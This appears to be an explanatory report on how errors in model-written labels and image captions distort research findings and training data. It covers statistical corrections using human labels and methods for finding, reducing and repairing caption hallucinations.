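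A small difference in a labeller's error rates between two groups can create a false finding. For example, if 20% of the tweets in each group are hostile, a labeller might recognise all of them but also mark harmless tweets as hostile, 10% of them in one group and 5% in the other. It would then report 28% hostile tweets in the first group and 24% in the second, although its labels would be 92% and 96% accurate. A larger dataset would make this false difference more convincing. It would be barely statistically significant with 1,000 tweets in each group, but highly significant with 10,000.

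Some of the measured errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels put a result just outside the significance threshold and model labels put it just inside, the study counts this as a false finding, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Error rates were highest in these borderline cases, with false differences in up to about 70% of them, but errors were also common far from the threshold.

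Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% led to wrong conclusions for 16% of hypotheses. The rate of wrong conclusions also had no clear relationship with how well human annotators agreed on a task. Today's models are more capable than those in the study, so they probably cause fewer false findings, but the gains from larger models were already shrinking. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lowered the overall risk only from 37% to 32%.

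A dishonest researcher could also try many models and prompts and report the most convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false one. That isn't very surprising, since they tried at least 90 combinations per task, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false result 99% of the time. More worryingly, they could reverse the direction of a real difference in 68% of cases.

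Many researchers do not guard against these problems. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on model labelling in the social sciences and found that 85 recommended the practice. More than half of those 85 ignored the need to validate the labels.

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Researchers can correct for a labeller's errors without finding every wrong label. They have people label a random sample of the texts, measure how far the model's total is off in that sample, and adjust the overall result. In prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

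$$\text{model's rate on all texts}+\left(\text{human rate on the sample}-\text{model's rate on the sample}\right)$$

Suppose a model marks 40% of 10,000 texts as positive. In a random sample of 500, it marks 42% as positive, while people mark 36% of the same texts as positive. The model's rate is therefore about six points too high, and the corrected estimate is $40+(36-42)=34\%$.

The human sample alone would have given 36%. The corrected estimate is lower because the model labelled a larger share of texts as positive in the sample than in the whole collection, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many positive texts by chance.

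The model's labels add useful information only if they agree with people's often enough. If the six-point difference came from 8% of texts that only the model marks as positive and 2% that only people do, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. To match that precision without the model, people would have to label more than twice as many texts. If the figures were 18% and 12%, the difference would still be six points, but the standard error would be 2.4, and researchers would do better to ignore the model. More refined versions of this correction therefore give the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable.

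Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, which estimate how a label varies with other features. It replaces each model label $\hat y_i$ with

$$\tilde y_i=\hat y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked text $i$ and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of checking it. In the example, $\pi_i$ is 500/10,000, or 0.05. If the model marks a checked text as positive (1) and a person marks it as negative (0), the new value is $1+20\times(0-1)=-19$. This makes no sense as a label for one text, but it stands in for similar mistakes among the texts nobody checked. Averaged over all 10,000 texts, these values again give 34%. The method works however biased the model is, provided that researchers know the checking probabilities and none of them is close to zero.

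A third method, confidence-driven inference, checks more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong and corrects for this uneven selection.

Another approach uses a judge's error rates. If it accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $b$ gets a measured score of $tb+f(1-b)$, so

$$b=\frac{\text{measured score}-f}{t-f}$$

If a judge accepts $t=90\%$ of right answers and $f=20\%$ of wrong ones, a measured score of 69% corresponds to a true accuracy of 70%. This conversion fails if the judge accepts more wrong answers from a model similar to itself than from others, so $t$ and $f$ need checking for each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimates. According to the paper, most evaluations still treat a judge's output as the truth or rely on makeshift corrections, such as combining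 results from several prompts.

### Why human labels alone can do best

Baumann and colleagues tested several of these methods on their hypotheses. Without correction, false differences appeared in 30 to 38% of cases, even when human labels replaced the model's on the texts people had checked. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to the intended 5%. Using only the 100 human labels gave a rate of about 10%.

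The corrections missed real differences more often than the uncorrected method did, by up to 60 percentage points. As the random labels showed, a method can produce few false findings simply because it rarely finds any difference at all.

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20% with 1,000 human labels alone, compared with 31 to 50% with model labels alone. Analyses that used only human labels also missed the fewest real differences at any given rate of false ones.

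Corrected estimates can do worse than human labels alone, probably because the correction must estimate how much weight to give the model labels. It makes that estimate from the same small human sample that it uses to measure the bias, which adds noise. If a good correction knew the best weight, it should never do worse, because it could give useless model labels a weight of zero. Comparing two groups probably adds to the problem by dividing the sample, so 100 labels may include very few positive texts from either group. The study doesn't test these explanations separately. But when people could label only very few texts, adding labels from a strong model sometimes reduced the overall risk.

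### How much human labelling can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit for the case that matters most to developers, in which the model being tested is at least as good as its judge. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased correction can increase the value of the human labels by more than a factor of

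$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers. The factor is therefore at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

For example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its judge makes 100 mistakes when marking the answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. Using the judge can then cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.8, from 1,000 to about 560. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, the factor is only 1.25, and people must still label 800.

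The factor stayed below two in almost every case on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and was often much smaller. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities helped slightly.

The models in these experiments are now old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model it marks. The savings can be greater when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit on savings rises from two to eight.

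## How can faulty captions and labels be found and repaired?

Developers can train a labeller to make fewer errors, check its captions afterwards, mix them with text from the web, or have people describe the images instead. In some experiments, each approach has improved the student models trained on the captions, though often not because the captions contained fewer false statements. Researchers who need only a total, such as the share of hostile tweets, can correct it statistically without fixing individual labels. Training data does need better individual captions, because a student model learns from each one.

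### Training a captioner to hallucinate less

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, built a captioner at the Chinese company Tencent in six steps:

1. GPT-4o described images in detail. It also received each image's web title, and could add a name from the title only if the image supported it.
2. People reviewed the descriptions, which still contained many hallucinations, and kept 43,408.
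3. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on these descriptions.
4. The new captioner wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images, and a critic chose the best and the worst. The critic combines a language model that splits a caption into details with a vision-language model that checks each detail. Both have 72 billion parameters.
5. The researchers trained the captioner on 218,000 of these pairs to prefer the better caption.
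6. When the gains levelled off, the improved captioner wrote captions for another 200,000 images, and training continued on 139,000 new pairs.

The method in step 5 is called direct preference optimisation. It minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the image with its prompt, $y_w$ the better caption and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability the captioner now gives a caption, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this training, and $\beta$ sets how closely it stays to its earlier behaviour. The function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, doubling the probability of the better caption and halving that of the worse one raises $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the loss from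 0.69 to 0.22.

This training relies entirely on the critic to judge accuracy, so it doesn't discourage errors that the critic can't detect. The critic would also tend to pick shorter captions, because they contain fewer chances for error, and the captioner would then learn to leave things out. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by selecting pairs so that the better and worse captions had similar average lengths.

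The table compares the results with two earlier datasets, using 1,000 captions for each row. CapsFusion merges web text with short model-written captions, and Recap-DataComp-1B contains captions written by a Llama-3-based model.

| Images from | Captions | Details per caption | False details | Captions with no false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion | Original | 2.6 | 14.0% | 72.3% |
| CapsFusion | New | 6.9 | 5.4% | 73.9% |
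| Recap-DataComp-1B | Original | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | New | 6.6 | 5.6% | 73.3% |

The new captions average roughly 0.4 false details each, about the same as CapsFusion's, but contain almost three times as many true ones. They have over three quarters fewer false details than Recap-DataComp-1B's captions and are nearly as detailed. In the full dataset of 100 million captions, 77.9% have no false details, and about 22 million have at least one.

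These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement of every detail. GPT-4o also wrote the first drafts of the training captions, so it may have overlooked errors that the captioner learned from it.

### What the students gained

Zhang and colleagues then trained one vision-language model on 20 million captions from the unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B and another on 20 million from the improved captioner. Earlier research on hallucinated training data had not compared an ordinary captioner's output with more accurate captions, and this experiment comes close to doing so.

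| Training captions | Average of 15 tests | Student's captions with no false detail | Average after fine-tuning | No false detail after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 53.1 | 68.4% | 57.5 | 39.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 52.1 | 33.8% | 58.0 | 43.6% |
| Unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.3 | 65.1% | 62.7 | 66.2% |
| Improved captioner | 59.4 | 73.9% | 63.4 | 71.9% |

The student hallucinated less when trained on the improved captions. Before fine-tuning, 26% of its captions contained a false detail, compared with 35% when it was trained on the unmodified ones. But its average score across 15 tests rose by only one point, and more than half of that gain came from the hallucination measure, which is one of the 15. Scores on the other 14 rose by about half a point on average, so a developer who chose a labeller by its effect on ordinary benchmarks would barely notice the difference.

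The improved captions also contained more names from web titles, so greater accuracy may not explain the whole gain. The student trained on web text probably scored well at first because it wrote short captions, and it lost that advantage after fine-tuning. Using all 100 million improved captions instead of 20 million didn't reduce hallucination further (72.6% of captions had no false detail), as would be expected if the remaining errors are mostly systematic.

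For image generators, Zhang and colleagues report that FID on COCO improved by 13.3 points, from 28.8 to 15.5, but 7.7 of those points came from replacing the test prompts with the new captions, before any fine-tuning. The evidence that fine-tuning helps is therefore weaker than the total improvement suggests.

The method also requires a lot of computation, in addition to the human review. Two 72-billion-parameter models have to examine four million captions, eight for each of half a million images. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) instead uses generated images as evidence for its preference pairs. The model captions a picture, an image generator draws new pictures from that caption, and objects that appear in both the original and the new pictures count as well supported. A television that the model invented should appear only in the new pictures.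 In the published examples, the trained model's descriptions fit the images better.

### How well can models check captions?

A checker can be applied to any finished dataset, whoever wrote it. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by the team behind HalDec-Bench, measured how well models recognise natural captioning errors. People marked 89,473 sentences as correct or incorrect. Most of the sentences came from six captioners, and the rest were prompts paired with pictures by two image generators. Each checker took one sentence and its image and scored how well they matched from 0 to 100.

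The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect checker scores 100%.

| Checker | All sentences | Share-Captioner's | GPT-4o's | Llama 4 109B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Llama 4 400B | 76.2 | 81.1 | 71.9 | 64.7 |
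| Llama 4 109B | 73.4 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 75.8 | 58.2 | 63.8 |
| SigLIP (similar to CLIP) | 52.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.9 |

CLIP-type models, which developers often use to filter web data because they are cheap, were little better than guessing.

Even the best checker would remove a lot of correct text. A checker with an AUROC of about 73% might catch two thirds of the wrong sentences while also flagging a third of the correct ones. Suppose 80 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, which is about the rate for GPT-4o's captions. Deleting every flagged sentence would remove 53 wrong sentences and 307 correct ones. This would lower the error rate from 8% to about 4% but lose a third of the correct information. A student model that mainly needs to learn about many different things could end up worse off.

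Errors by better captioners were generally harder to detect. Checkers had particular trouble with wrong numbers and with which way something faces. They gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not these were correct, even though they had no information about where a sentence came from. Saito and colleagues suggest that models favour these opening overviews because their training data contains so many of them.

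Repairing a sentence requires finding the wrong words, which was harder still. In sentences known to contain an error, Llama 4 400B scored only 24.2 out of 100 for locating it.

Newer models are probably better checkers than GPT-5, but they may also have to check captions from better models. Checking also takes considerable compute, since 100 million captions of five sentences each require 500 million checks. AlignBench measures only how well models find errors, not how filtering affects models trained on the captions.

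### Why a labeller overlooks its own errors

Llama 4 109B was a better checker than GPT-4o overall, but each model was worse than the other at checking its own captions. This can't be because one model's errors were harder to find, since they would have been harder for both checkers.

If a captioner wrongly describes a blurred object next to a monitor as a printer, it will probably accept that caption when checking its own work, because it again relies on the association between monitors and printers. A different model with a similar image encoder or similar training data may also accept the caption.

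Self-checking works better when an error depends on something that a separate question removes, such as the preceding words (as with the objects that LLaVA-1.5 described and then denied) or the format of the original question (as in self-validation).

A checker that shares the labeller's weaknesses also changes the mix of errors that remain. In an invented example, a labeller makes 100 errors, 40 of them from weaknesses the checker shares. The checker misses all 40 and catches 48 of the other 60. That leaves 52 errors, of which 77% come from the shared weaknesses, up from 40% before checking. The dataset has about half as many errors, but they are more systematic, which makes them easier for a student model to learn.

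Combining two checkers helps if they miss different errors. Averaging the scores of GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 109B raised AUROC on Share-Captioner's sentences from 81.5 with GPT-5 mini alone to 86.0. On sentences Llama 4 had written itself, adding its scores lowered AUROC from 73.0 to 72.3. Developers who cross-check captions with several models should therefore probably leave out the model that wrote them.

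### Training a checker on real or planted errors

Developers can also train a model to find errors. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) trained video models to mark the hallucinated words in a caption. They compared training on captions in which people had marked errors a captioning model had made with training on captions into which Llama 3.3 70B had inserted errors.

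They scored the checkers with

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of marked words that really were hallucinated and $R$ is the share of hallucinated words that the checker marked. The formula gives more weight to $P$, so it penalises false alarms more than missed errors.

The checker scored 55.6% with 500 human-annotated examples and 42.5% with 500 synthetic ones. It needed about 5,000 synthetic examples to reach 55.8%, so one human-annotated example was worth about ten synthetic ones. The synthetic set may still cost less, because using a model to insert errors is so cheap.

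Part of the human advantage may come from a closer match with the test, which used natural errors by two older captioners. The test also contained no error-free captions, so it doesn't measure how often a checker would wrongly flag a correct caption. The best version, trained on a larger synthetic set, scored 57.2%. Its marks were right 68.6% of the time, but it missed about two thirds of the hallucinated words. Nakada and colleagues did not test captioners trained on repaired captions.

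*Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) describes a system that removes false statements from captions and adds missing details. In a test of the system, GPT-4o used only the caption to answer questions about which objects were in an image. Its answers were more accurate with the repaired captions, so the system had improved the captions, at least in which objects they mentioned.

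### Keeping some of the web text

Mixing synthetic captions with the original web text takes almost no extra work, because developers already have both. Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple tested such mixtures in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). To limit hallucination, they first trained their captioner on human-written captions instead of GPT-4's output. The captioner wrote short captions of 10 to 15 tokens, with about 2 statements on average, longer ones of 40 to 60 tokens, with about 8, and dense ones that mostly exceeded 100 tokens, with about 12.

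They trained three kinds of student: CLIP, a multimodal language model called MM1, and an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 3. The table shows CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures and at finding the right caption for a COCO picture, MM1's average score after fine-tuning, and the generator's GenEval score for following prompts. For MM1, the researchers joined each image's two captions into one.

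| Training captions | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, finding captions | MM1 | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 65.7 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Short synthetic | 49.1 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| Longer synthetic | 27.3 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 59.1 |
| Web text and short synthetic | 66.6 | 66.7 | 57.7 | 65.5 |
| Web text and longer synthetic | 66.2 | 65.8 | 58.2 | 67.4 |
| Dense synthetic | – | – | 58.7 | – |

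CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by more than half when it was trained on only the longer synthetic captions, without the web text, although those captions matched the pictures better. Lai and colleagues found that web text mentions more distinct things. A captioner may write "a small brown dog" where the web text gives the breed, and ImageNet labels dogs by breed.

But much of the accuracy was lost because the CLIP model trained on longer synthetic captions hadn't learned to connect pictures with short class names. It could still distinguish the pictures. A simple classifier trained on its image embeddings reached 75.7%, close to the 78.3% for web text. CLIP did best overall with about 40 to 50% web text.

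The image generator also did best with a mixture, and its GenEval score peaked when half the captions were synthetic. OpenAI used 95% synthetic captions for DALL-E 3, so the best share probably depends on the captioner and the length of the prompts.

For MM1, the dense synthetic captions alone gave the best average score after fine-tuning, although they probably contained the most hallucinations. The student also scored slightly higher on POPE than it did with web text (85.1 against 84.6). The averages differ by only about a point, so another training run could easily change the order. Still, there is no sign here that hallucinations in the dense captions outweighed the benefit of their detail.

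Mixing synthetic captions with web text adds names and facts that the captioner can't supply, but it also adds the web text's errors and doesn't remove any false statements from the synthetic captions. Having the captioner merge the two texts instead was less effective for CLIP, which reached only 39.0% on ImageNet with merged captions alone.

Developers can also give the labeller an existing caption as a guide. Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Omni-Embed-Mini* for most of the training data for a model that searches text, images, sound and video. Training on the resulting detailed captions gave an average score of 30.8 across speech, audio, images and video, versus 23.8 with the original captions. The comparison doesn't show whether the guide reduced hallucinations. The researchers didn't check the captions for accuracy, and they warn that any bias in a single captioner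 affects the whole dataset instead of averaging out.

### Captions spoken by people

People rarely type long descriptions, and those who are paid to do so may paste in a chatbot's answer. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by having annotators describe images aloud. Annotators for the PixMo-Cap dataset spoke for at least 60 seconds, a minimum later raised to 90, guided by seven questions. The recordings also gave evidence that a person had produced each description. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model without access to the images turned the transcripts into captions. These averaged 196 words, compared with 11 for captions in the COCO dataset.

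The dataset has 1.3 million transcripts for 712,000 images, which means at least 21,000 hours of speech. GPIC's captioning model would take about 11 chip-hours to caption the same number of images, although its captions may be shorter.

Deitke and colleagues also had GPT-4o caption the same images and trained a student model on those captions. Caption F1 combines the precision and recall of the student's own captions.

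| Captions used in training | Caption F1 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken, 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o, the same images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| Spoken, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| ShareGPT4V and a similar set, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| None | – | 74.9 |

Training on human captions made the student slightly better at captioning, but training on GPT-4o's captions led to slightly better test scores. Human raters preferred the student trained on GPT-4o's captions in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. Using people instead of GPT-4o to write the captions therefore brought no clear overall gain. The choice of images seems to have mattered more, since the ShareGPT4V student did much worse at captioning than the one trained on a similar number of PixMo images. The 11-test average shows little of the effect of caption training, because even a student with none came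 within two or three points of the others.

Spoken captions can contain errors too. *ViCrit* (2025), which reuses PixMo-Cap to test hallucination detection, reports that some of the captions were wrong. OpenAI's o3 corrected them, and then people checked each one.

For *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Allen Institute for AI used PixMo-Cap again and extended the method to 104,000 videos. The researchers also had the earlier Molmo model describe individual frames, and a language model merged these descriptions with the human narration. Adding the frame descriptions raised the student's caption recall from 13.3% to 25.4% but lowered its precision from 66.7% to 59.5%. Some of the drop in precision may not be due to hallucination, because the scoring compared captions with what annotators had mentioned, so a true detail that nobody mentioned could count as wrong.

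Lin, Ghorpade and colleagues (2025), in *DenseAnnotate*, collected spoken descriptions of images and 3D scenes in 20 languages from more than 1,000 people. The researchers cite earlier work in which speaking was 40% faster than typing. After fine-tuning on their image captions, a model wrote captions closer to human ones than it had before, in most languages tested. They did not compare it with a model trained on synthetic captions, so the gain may come from the extra languages and detail instead of greater accuracy.

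People's effort yields more captions when they correct a labeller's training examples instead of captioning the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues obtained about 2,300 captions for every description their reviewers kept. But an error the reviewers miss can recur thousands of times, so it makes sense to save some of their time for checking the finished captions. A tool such as Symbal, which searches for systematic errors, could help them decide where to look.
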